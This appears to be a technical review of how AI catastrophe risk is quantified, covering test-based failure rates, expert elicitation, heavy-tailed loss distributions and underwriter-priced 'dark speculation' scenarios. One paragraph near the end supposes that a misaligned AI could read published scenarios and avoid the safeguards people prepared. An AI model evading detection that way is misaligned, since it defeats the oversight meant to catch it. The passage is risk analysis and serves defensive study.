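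Testing a model on more tasks doesn't always make estimates more precise. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) consider a researcher who makes n attempts at each of many tasks and wants to know the chance that k attempts at a task would all fail. (In a safety test, an attempt "succeeds" if it produces the unwanted output.) If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, the chance of k failures is the average of (1 − p)^k across tasks, which depends on the first k moments of p. The results of n attempts per task determine only the first n moments, however many tasks the researcher includes. Using published data on math and programming problems, Singh and Singh calculated that 16 attempts per task leave the chance of 1,000 failures in a row uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty fell to about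 3% on one set of math problems.

An analyst can get a single answer by assuming a distribution for p. Kazdan and colleagues assume a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, and their method predicted their data better than earlier methods did. Singh and Singh don't reject such models, but they point out that the extra precision comes from the assumed distribution.

### From failure rates to losses

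Tests of AI models can help estimate λ, the frequency of loss events in the compound Poisson model. If users send N queries drawn from the test distribution, the expected number of unwanted outputs is N times the average p.

Most of that average can come from queries too rare to appear in the test. In the earlier example, where one query in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10,000, the fitted line implies an average p of about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that average comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000. A billion queries would produce about 1,300 unwanted outputs, or between 800 and 7,000 if the slope is off by one standard error.

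Few unwanted outputs cause a loss, because someone has to act on a harmful answer and other safeguards have to fail. If 1 in 1,000 of these outputs led to a loss, λ would be 1.3 for the billion queries. That fraction would have to come from other evidence, since tests examine only the model's output.

Severity has to be estimated separately. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and λ is 1.3, the expected loss is $3.9 million when α = 1.5, $14 million when α = 1.1, and infinite when α = 0.8. The tail of the scores can't be used to estimate α, because it describes how p varies between queries. A query with a p of 1 in a million may lead to far more harm than one with a p of ½.

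Banks similarly separate the risk of a loan into the probability of default, the amount at stake and the share they would lose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts this approach to AI agents. Testing an agent's outputs helps estimate the probability of failure, but the amount at stake and the share lost depend on what the agent controls and how far the damage spreads.

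Researchers can estimate the tail of the losses themselves when every outcome is assigned a numerical loss, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and penalties. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to an agent's losses. The estimate of the distribution's shape parameter, ξ, depends on the losses built into the task, so applying it to a real catastrophe would require knowing how large the losses from that catastrophe would be.

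## Expert estimates and causal risk models

Tests can help estimate how often AI systems fail, but analysts still have to estimate how large the losses would be. Where there are no loss records, they ask experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for accidents at power plants, and since 2025 several research groups have done it for AI.

### From answers to an estimate

A structured elicitation splits a harm into steps, because experts may know something about each step even if they have no idea of the total. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) write the expected yearly loss from one type of cyberattack as

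attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In the compound Poisson model, the first three factors multiply to the frequency λ, and the fourth is the mean severity E[Z]. The chance of success is itself a product over the stages of an attack, such as entering a network and moving through it:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) · P(s₂ | s₁, B) · … · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ means success at stage i and B is an AI model's score on a test of hacking skill. (Conditioning on only the previous stage is exact if no stage can succeed unless all the earlier ones have.) A Bayesian network represents these dependencies as a diagram, with arrows between the quantities and a probability distribution for each quantity given those that point to it.

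The experts then supply the numbers:

1. Each expert privately gives a best guess for a quantity, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two.
2. The experts read and discuss one another's answers. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement.
3. Each expert privately revises their answers.
4. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each revised answer.
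5. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a distribution for the result.

Using one expert's answers at a time keeps pessimistic estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks costing $1 million each and another expects 100 costing $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost per attack gives only about $300 million.

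Uncertainty grows as a causal chain gets longer. If six independent factors are log-normal and each has a 90% range spanning a factor of 10, their product has a 90% range spanning a factor of about 280. The product's mean is more than four times its median.

The simulated distribution describes the experts' uncertainty about the expected yearly loss, so its variance does not measure how much losses vary from one attack to the next.

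### Estimates for cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single step, in which a criminal group develops malware and deploys it against a large company. They told experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, then asked how that chance would change if an AI model could solve increasingly hard puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the questions. The estimates were 30–35% for the models available at the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

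The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates moved further apart after discussion. For the fourth of five puzzles, the recorded estimates in one group were 55%, 40% and 60% before discussion and 60%, 55% and 60% after it. In the other group, they went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. The gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The first group thought the puzzles were close to real malware development, while the second thought real attacks were much messier. Agreement within a panel may therefore depend on which experts talk to each other.

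The larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues covers nine types of attack. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, a single type of attack required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the panel considered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

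For the other eight types, the estimates came from a language model simulating five experts. On ransomware, where the researchers could compare it with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The results suggest that the best AI models of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine types. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

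### Estimates for epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) on biological risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

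Righetti (2025) estimates deaths as well as probabilities in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups. It multiplies six factors, from the number of people with the means to attempt an attack to the death toll if an attack caused an epidemic. The table shows Righetti's estimates with 90% ranges. The second column gives the estimates assuming that AI passes two specified capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards.

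| | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Righetti calls the figures in the bottom row "expected deaths", but they are medians of the simulated results. If those results are roughly log-normal, their ranges imply means of 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year, about four times the medians. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

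The means also depend on how the model treats the worst epidemics. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the historical and survey sources Righetti compared imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, those averages drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so these very rare epidemics account for much of the mean. In a log-normal distribution with Righetti's 90% range, they would contribute only about 3% of the mean.

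Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with the AI capabilities. This was fairly close to Righetti's estimate, but they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first. Individual reviewers differed far more, and some of their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap, so at least one range in each such pair must exclude the true value.

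### A survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest expert panel so far. Between September and November 2025, the 272 experts answered up to three rounds of questions on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

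If companies and governments add no further safeguards, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, it is 21%, or 12% with "pragmatic" safeguards. Experts mostly agreed that the typical harm would be "substantial", but differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

These answers don't determine a mean loss, because the top level has no upper limit. If every catastrophic outcome were financial, a 21% chance of one would add $21 billion to the expected loss at $100 billion per catastrophe, and $2.1 trillion at $10 trillion. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

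The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### Checking the experts

Nobody can yet score these forecasts of catastrophe, but some of the intermediate predictions have been tested. Most participants in the biological study expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025.

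Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic biology tasks, with or without access to language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions from 77 forecasters. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three main tasks.

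| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The error in the second column is unlikely to be due to chance. The result of 5.2% corresponds to 4 of 77 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%.

The same forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Half of the answers fell between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range, and the rest lay outside it. The median matches the earlier panel's baseline, even though AI had by then met the condition under which that panel's median was 1.5%. (The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak.)

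Calibration weighting is the standard response to doubts about experts' accuracy. The analyst asks experts some questions with known answers, then gives more weight to the experts whose ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. Parry and colleagues similarly ranked forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes. The most accurate fifth gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, with half of their answers between 0.01% and 0.725%. Selecting for accuracy lowered the median by less than half, and those two bounds still differ by a factor of about 70.

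Questions like these can't test the far tail. By the rule of three, checking an expert's 99.9th percentiles would take about 3,000 questions with known answers.

### Why quantiles do not determine the mean

Even perfectly accurate quantiles would not determine the mean. If experts agree that the median loss from some event is $1 billion and the 95th percentile is $50 billion, the mean still depends on how large the losses above the 95th percentile are.

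For a log-normal distribution, the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median, so σ = ln 50/1.645 = 2.38. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about $17 billion.

For a generalized Pareto distribution starting at zero, the ratio of the two quantiles is

(20^ξ − 1)/(2^ξ − 1) = 50,

which gives ξ ≈ 1.5. Since this is above 1, the mean is infinite. A Weibull distribution can also pass through both points. The three distributions compare as follows:

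| | Weibull | Log-normal | Generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 75th percentile | $6.4 billion | $5.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 95th percentile | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 99.9th percentile | $470 billion | $1.6 trillion | $19 trillion |
| Mean | $11 billion | $17 billion | infinite |
| Mean with losses capped at $100 trillion | $11 billion | $17 billion | $97 billion |

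The two answers give a lower limit on the mean. At least 45% of losses are between $1 billion and $50 billion, and 5% are above $50 billion, so the mean is at least 0.45 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $50 billion, or $2.95 billion. They give no upper limit, because the top 5% of losses could be any size.

Asking an expert for more quantiles helps only a little. To choose between the log-normal and the generalized Pareto distribution, the expert would have to know whether the 75th percentile was $5.0 billion or $3.9 billion. Even then, the expert would be assuming that one formula describes both ordinary and extreme losses. The losses above the highest quantile remain unknown, however many quantiles the expert gives.

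If the experts are overconfident and their $50 billion figure is really the 90th percentile, the log-normal mean rises from $17 billion to $106 billion.

Analysts usually settle the matter by choosing a distribution in advance. In Righetti's survey, the software by default fitted a log-normal distribution to each reviewer's 5th and 95th percentiles. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use PERT distributions for quantities such as damage. These have a minimum and a maximum, so all their moments are finite. For quantities that can't be negative, the 95th percentile of a PERT distribution is also at most about 3.5 times its median, so the distribution could not fit the two answers above. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and recommend modeling that tail separately.

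### Pooling experts

The usual way to combine experts is to average their probabilities. If expert i has weight wᵢ, the pooled probability of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = w₁P₁(X > x) + … + wₖPₖ(X > x).

In an average of experts' loss distributions, as in an average over comparison classes, the heaviest tail dominates at large enough losses. If one expert's distribution has an infinite mean, the pooled mean is therefore infinite too, however small that expert's weight.

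Suppose nine of ten equally weighted experts give the log-normal distribution from the table and one gives the generalized Pareto. Compared with the log-normal alone, the pooled distribution has the same median and 95th percentile, and its 99.9th percentile rises only from $1.6 trillion to $2.1 trillion, but the one generalized Pareto estimate makes its mean infinite.

Other pooling rules give different answers. Righetti takes the median of the reviewers' answers at each percentile. Using the median at every percentile here would give a mean of $17 billion, and the tenth expert's estimate would have no effect. Another rule multiplies the experts' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. For Pareto-type tails, this averages the tail indices (α). Two equally weighted experts with α = 0.8 and α = 1.5 get a pooled α of 1.15 and a finite mean, whereas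 averaging their probabilities gives an α of 0.8 and an infinite mean. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether the mean is finite, even when the evidence about losses is the same.

### When the model itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this assumption matters most when the estimated probability is very low. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

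P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

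A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations.

One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the problem never goes away. They reply that using independent arguments reduces the problem. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

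Model error makes little difference to AI risk probabilities of several percent, but it can greatly change the estimated chance of the largest losses. Under the log-normal distribution in the table, the chance that a loss exceeds $10 trillion is about 1 in 18,500. If there is a 10% chance that the generalized Pareto distribution is correct instead, the estimate rises to about 1 in 5,000.

A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Righetti's model excludes states and larger groups, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Even if the models are accurate for the pathways they cover, the sum of their results is only a lower limit on total expected loss.

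### Ranking instead of pricing

The main defense of expert estimates is that people have to make decisions before better data is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't make their estimates accurate enough to set a premium.

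The estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards. In one scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic was 1.25% without extra safeguards. It was about two-thirds lower, at 0.4%, if AI companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. If the safeguards don't change how deadly the remaining epidemics are, the yearly chance of exceeding any given death toll above 100,000 also falls by about two-thirds. This holds even if the mean death toll is infinite.

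Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs, one at a time or several together, and can show where safeguards or better data would help most. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year after a large increase in the share of science graduates able to carry out an attack, and below 33,000 after a large increase in the share willing to try. With both increases, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that all four factors in their cyber models contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain.

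Ranking different kinds of catastrophe is harder, because the order can depend on the tails of their loss distributions. Suppose two events are equally likely, but losses from the first follow the log-normal distribution in the table and losses from the second follow the generalized Pareto. The first is slightly more likely to cost more than $10 billion, but the second is 28 times more likely to cost more than $10 trillion.

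## Written scenarios priced by underwriters

The experts in these studies estimated harms that researchers had already described to them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call dark speculation for catastrophes that nobody has listed yet. One group writes detailed accounts of imaginary catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. The precedent is the US Treasury's yearly survey of insurers about terrorism.

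### The terrorism insurance data call

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. The U.S. Treasury collects information from those insurers in a yearly "data call". The Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that there have been too few terrorist attacks for insurers to predict losses from past claims. Since 2017, each data call has therefore included an imaginary attack, and all but the small insurers must report what it would cost them.

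The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over Ashburn, Virginia, damaging eleven data centers. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes a week to recover fully. The Treasury specifies many of the details that determine the loss, such as the share of property destroyed at each distance from the explosion, the share of workers killed, and how quickly the cloud services return.

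The table totals the answers from all categories of insurer that had to respond. The first two rows come from the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024).

| Data call | Place of the imaginary attack | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta (a radioactive car bomb) | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion |
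| 2026 | Ashburn | $14.6 billion |

These totals leave out small insurers, liability claims and uninsured losses. The Ashburn figure may also be too high for a single attack, because almost 90% of it is cyber losses and the Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $2 billion if provider X failed and $1 billion if provider Y failed, and another would lose the reverse. They would report $4 billion between them, although either failure would cost them only $3 billion.

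The Treasury never asks how likely the attack is, so the answers help estimate severity but not frequency. It gets probabilities from a commercial cyber model. In one exercise, it used the model to simulate 10,000 years of ransomware attacks on an email provider for a group of 23 small insurers. Their combined losses exceeded $51.6 million in 1 year in 20, and $1.7 billion in 1 year in 1,000. A Pareto tail through those two points would have an index α of about 1.1, but that figure reflects the model's assumptions, not a record of such attacks.

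The nuclear industry also began with scenarios and added probabilities later. In the 1950s, Brookhaven National Laboratory studied three hypothetical accidents at a reactor 30 miles from a major city. Its estimates of property damage ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion, a 14,000-fold difference for the same reactor. The Rasmussen Report of 1975 was the first to apply probabilistic methods to core meltdowns. It concluded that accidents were more likely than experts had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant.

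### How dark speculation works

Carpenter and colleagues add a probability to each scenario and repeat the exercise indefinitely:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, setting out what happens and what each person and AI system does.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates the probability of the catastrophe over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
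4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the account and the new total.
6. It writes another account, and the process starts again.

The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A scenario should include a point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. In this example, a monitoring system could have alerted the security agencies when the terrorist made the request to the model. A scenario can suggest a safeguard even if the underwriters' numbers are poor.

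The paper classifies catastrophes as observed, imagined or unimagined, and each round moves one from unimagined to imagined. The model assumes that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it.

The total in step 4 is the process-knowable risk estimate. Leaving aside gradual losses, which the method ignores, it is

expected yearly loss = Σ λₖ · E[Zₖ],

where the sum covers every observed or imagined kind of catastrophe k, λₖ is its yearly rate and E[Zₖ] is its mean loss. For an observed kind, the rate is the number of events divided by the number of years, and the mean loss is the average of the recorded losses. For an imagined kind, both numbers come from the underwriters. Catastrophes that nobody has imagined add nothing to the sum, so even perfect estimates would give only a lower limit on the true expected loss.

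Suppose the underwriters have priced two scenarios. Scenario A has a rate of 1% a year and would cost $50 billion. Scenario B has a rate of 0.1% a year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $50 billion + 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1.5 billion a year.

The paper is inconsistent about this step. One formula multiplies each scenario's rate by its loss and adds the results, while another divides that sum by the number of rounds, which would give $0.75 billion. Adding is correct if the scenarios are different events, and averaging if they are repeated estimates of the same one.

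An agency would also have to decide which class of events each rate covers. A car bomb on one street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday has a probability of almost zero, so the scenario has to stand for a wider class of attacks. Suppose such attacks have a total rate of 1% a year, spread equally across 50 cities. The rate for Atlanta alone is 0.02%, and an agency that priced only Atlanta would miss 98% of the risk. If it wrote a scenario for each city and the underwriters gave the national rate every time, it would count the same risk 50 times. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that analysts must define events that don't overlap, and ask which details of a scenario affect its frequency and severity, but they don't give a rule for choosing the class.

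### What an analyst who does not speculate misses

To measure the benefit, the paper compares the estimate with that of an analyst who does no organized speculation. This analyst still notices a share π of the risk from imagined events, through casual thought or reading. The analyst's estimate is therefore too low by

(1 − π) · Σ λₖ · E[Zₖ],

where the sum now covers only imagined events. With π = 20%, the analyst would put the expected loss from A and B at $0.3 billion a year and miss the other $1.2 billion.

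The variance is too small by the same share. If each scenario has a fixed loss, the standard deviation of the yearly loss from A and B is

√(0.01 × 50² + 0.001 × 1,000²) ≈ 32, in billions of dollars.

The analyst would get $14 billion. (The paper calls the square of this quantity the variance of the estimate. It actually measures how much losses would vary from year to year if the underwriters' numbers were right, not how wrong those numbers might be.)

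Carpenter and colleagues conclude that this analyst underestimates the frequency of catastrophes but not necessarily their severity. The error in severity depends on which events the analyst notices. An analyst who thought of A but not B would estimate the mean loss per catastrophe at $50 billion instead of $136 billion.

They also consider an analyst who improves over time, and find that organized speculation then helps most in the early rounds. The printed formula for the share noticed in round r is

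πᵣ = π_max − e^(−ψ(r−1)) · π₁,

where π₁ is meant to be the starting share, π_max the highest share the analyst can reach and ψ the speed of improvement. In the first round this gives π_max − π₁ instead of π₁, which contradicts their claim that speculation is worth more when the analyst starts with a lower share. Replacing the final π₁ with (π_max − π₁) corrects the starting value, and all their conclusions about this analyst then hold.

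The comparison favors speculation because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. If a scenario adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, leaving it out causes an error of $1 billion, but pricing it at more than $2 billion causes a larger one. Underwriters could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, given that the middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak spanned a factor of 200. An insurer might still prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

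Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average to zero. Such errors would raise the variance without biasing the mean. But errors in estimates of rare events are more likely to be multiplicative. If underwriters are equally likely to estimate ten times the true loss or a tenth of it, their estimates average about five times the true loss.

### How one scenario can determine the variance

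Now suppose that the agency writes a third scenario, C, which the underwriters expect once in 100,000 years at a cost of $100 trillion.

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Added to the mean | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.02% |
| B | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1% |
| C | 0.001% | $100 trillion | $1 billion | 99% |

Adding C raises the mean from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year and the standard deviation from $32 billion to $318 billion. Even if the agency's numbers for A and B were perfect, its estimate of the variance without C was about a hundredth of the new one.

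The new figures depend on a rate that nobody can check. The mean would be $1.6 billion and the standard deviation $105 billion if C happened once in a million years, but $11.5 billion and $1 trillion if it happened once in 10,000 years. Averaging the underwriters' answers would not resolve this uncertainty. If nine underwriters said once in a million years and a tenth said once in 10,000 years, the average rate would be about once in 92,000 years, and more than 90% of it would come from the tenth underwriter's answer.

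As the agency writes more scenarios, the mean settles down only if the rates fall fast enough as the losses grow. C costs 100 times as much as B and is 100 times rarer, so each adds $1 billion to the mean. A Pareto tail with α = 1 follows the same pattern. Every further hundredfold increase in loss adds as much as the last, so the mean is infinite. But any finite list of scenarios with finite losses has a finite mean and variance, so the agency could never find an infinite mean this way. Its estimate would keep growing until the writers stopped or the losses reached the world's total wealth.

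Carpenter and colleagues suggest writing another scenario whenever its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. The benefit includes better estimates of the mean and variance, and any safeguards the scenario suggests. C adds about 98 times as much to the variance as A and B combined, so a rule that puts much weight on the variance would favor the most extreme scenarios. The agency would also have to guess the benefit of a scenario that nobody has imagined yet.

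### Which results hold for heavy tails

Real scenarios would have a range of possible losses, and that range could have a heavy tail. The model assumes that the mean loss is finite, and its proofs use the moment-generating function

M(s) = E[e^(sZ)].

The first derivative of M at s = 0 is E[Z], and the second is E[Z²]. If events occur at a Poisson rate λ per year, the moment generating function of the total yearly loss is e^(λ(M(s) − 1)). Its first derivative at zero gives a mean of λE[Z], and its second derivative at zero, minus the square of the mean, gives a variance of λE[Z²].

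These derivatives require M to be finite on both sides of zero, which no heavy-tailed loss allows. For a Pareto loss with minimum m,

M(s) = ∫ e^(sz) · αm^α / z^(α+1) dz, from m to infinity.

For any s above zero, the exponential eventually outgrows the power of z in the denominator, so the integral is infinite. This is true for every α, even α = 10, where the mean and variance are finite.

The main results don't need this function, because Wald's formulas give the same mean and variance. The formula for the mean requires only that E[Z] is finite, and the formula for the variance only that E[Z²] is. Another fix is to use negative values of s, where M(s) is always finite because losses are never negative. As s approaches zero from below, the slope of M approaches E[Z].

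For a Pareto tail, the result on the mean therefore holds when α is above 1, and the result on the variance when α is above 2. If α is between 1 and 2, both variances are infinite as long as the analyst who doesn't speculate notices any share of the risk, so their difference is undefined. If α is 1 or less, the same is true of the means.

The missing share affects the mean and variance in direct proportion, but it does not affect all higher moments that way, contrary to another statement in the appendix. The fourth moment around the mean, for example, includes three times the square of the variance. If the analyst notices a share π of the risk, that term is multiplied by π² rather than π.

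A version that works for every tail replaces the moments with the yearly rate of losses above an amount x:

Σ λₖ · P(Zₖ > x).

If an analyst notices only a share π of each kind of event, their estimate of the rate of losses above x omits the same share, 1 − π, of the true rate at every x, even if the mean loss is infinite. The rate is also much less sensitive to extreme scenarios. Adding scenario C raises the variance about 99-fold but raises the rate of losses above $100 billion only from 0.1% to 0.101% a year. An agency could publish these rates for several values of x instead of a single expected loss.

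### Exaggerated scenarios

Asking people to imagine catastrophes could make them too afraid of AI. Carpenter and colleagues consider scenarios whose expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay the technology. If the writers and underwriters both exaggerate, the regulator could impose an unjustified ban that an analyst who ignored the scenario would have avoided. Carpenter and colleagues find this more likely in the early rounds, but only because they divide by the number of rounds. If the regulator adds up the scenarios instead, later ones never dilute an exaggerated one.

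They reply that separating the writers from the underwriters guards against exaggeration. Writers can make a catastrophe as terrible as they like, but the underwriters can assign it a very low rate. The paper's condition for this to improve the estimate can't be met as printed, because it requires a quantity that the paper defines as negative to be greater than a positive one. The formulas for the mean and variance give a simpler condition. If a writer inflates the loss in B from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, the underwriters must cut the rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, to leave the mean unchanged, and a hundredfold to leave the variance unchanged.

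Having different people write and price the scenarios is plausible, since people who didn't invent a story have less reason to defend it. But underwriters still need some way to tell an exaggerated scenario from a real danger. The lack of past catastrophes is little help, because by the rule of three it would take about 300,000 years without one to show that a catastrophe's rate is below 0.001% a year. The terrorism data call doesn't show whether underwriters can tell the difference, because insurers can't call its scenarios unlikely. They would have to start estimating probabilities for the data call to give less weight to implausible catastrophes. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that it already does so by combining scenarios with the discipline of underwriting.

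### Connected events, biased writers and strategic AI

The compound Poisson model treats catastrophes as independent, although the paper acknowledges that one can cause another, as when damage to a power grid disrupts financial markets. Such dependence affects the variance of the example less than C does. If B happens only when A causes it, one time in ten, and their losses add up, the mean is still $1.5 billion and the standard deviation rises only from $32 billion to $33.5 billion. The effect would be greater if A and B together did more damage than the sum of their separate losses, because the mean would rise too.

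Writers may also favor scenarios that are dramatic or resemble events they already know. Carpenter and colleagues recommend using varied teams and auditing how they choose scenarios. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. That holds only if the underwriters' estimates are accurate enough for an added scenario to bring the total closer to the truth. Writers may also become overconfident and underestimate the risk from events they haven't imagined.

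A misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might read the published scenarios and avoid the actions that people were prepared to detect, which would make it more likely to do something nobody had imagined. The imagined catastrophes would then happen less often and the published estimate would fall, but the total risk might not change. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. This would also hide them from human attackers, but it conflicts with the step of publishing each scenario and would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

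### Existing exercises

Nobody has published a trial of dark speculation on AI catastrophes, but the Lloyd's insurance market in London has done something similar for a cyberattack on a major payment system. Lloyd's considered a major, a severe and an extreme version of the attack, with yearly probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. The estimated losses to the world economy over five years range from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). If the weights are the three probabilities, the expected loss is their sum, 3.94%, times $3.5 trillion, or about $138 billion a year. But Lloyd's says in *Research methodology* that its scenarios are meant to help people think creatively about plausible futures, not to predict outcomes accurately.

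In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, surveyed 144 people at firms in the Lloyd's market, 94% of them underwriters (CIR Magazine, *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*). They scored four written AI scenarios out of 5 for viability and magnitude. The Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports that the professional indemnity scenario, in which AI gives a client bad advice, had the highest potential impact. Each scenario was about a sentence long, and all four described fairly ordinary insurance claims, such as an injury in a self-driving car. The scores can't go into the estimator either, because they aren't yearly rates or dollar losses.

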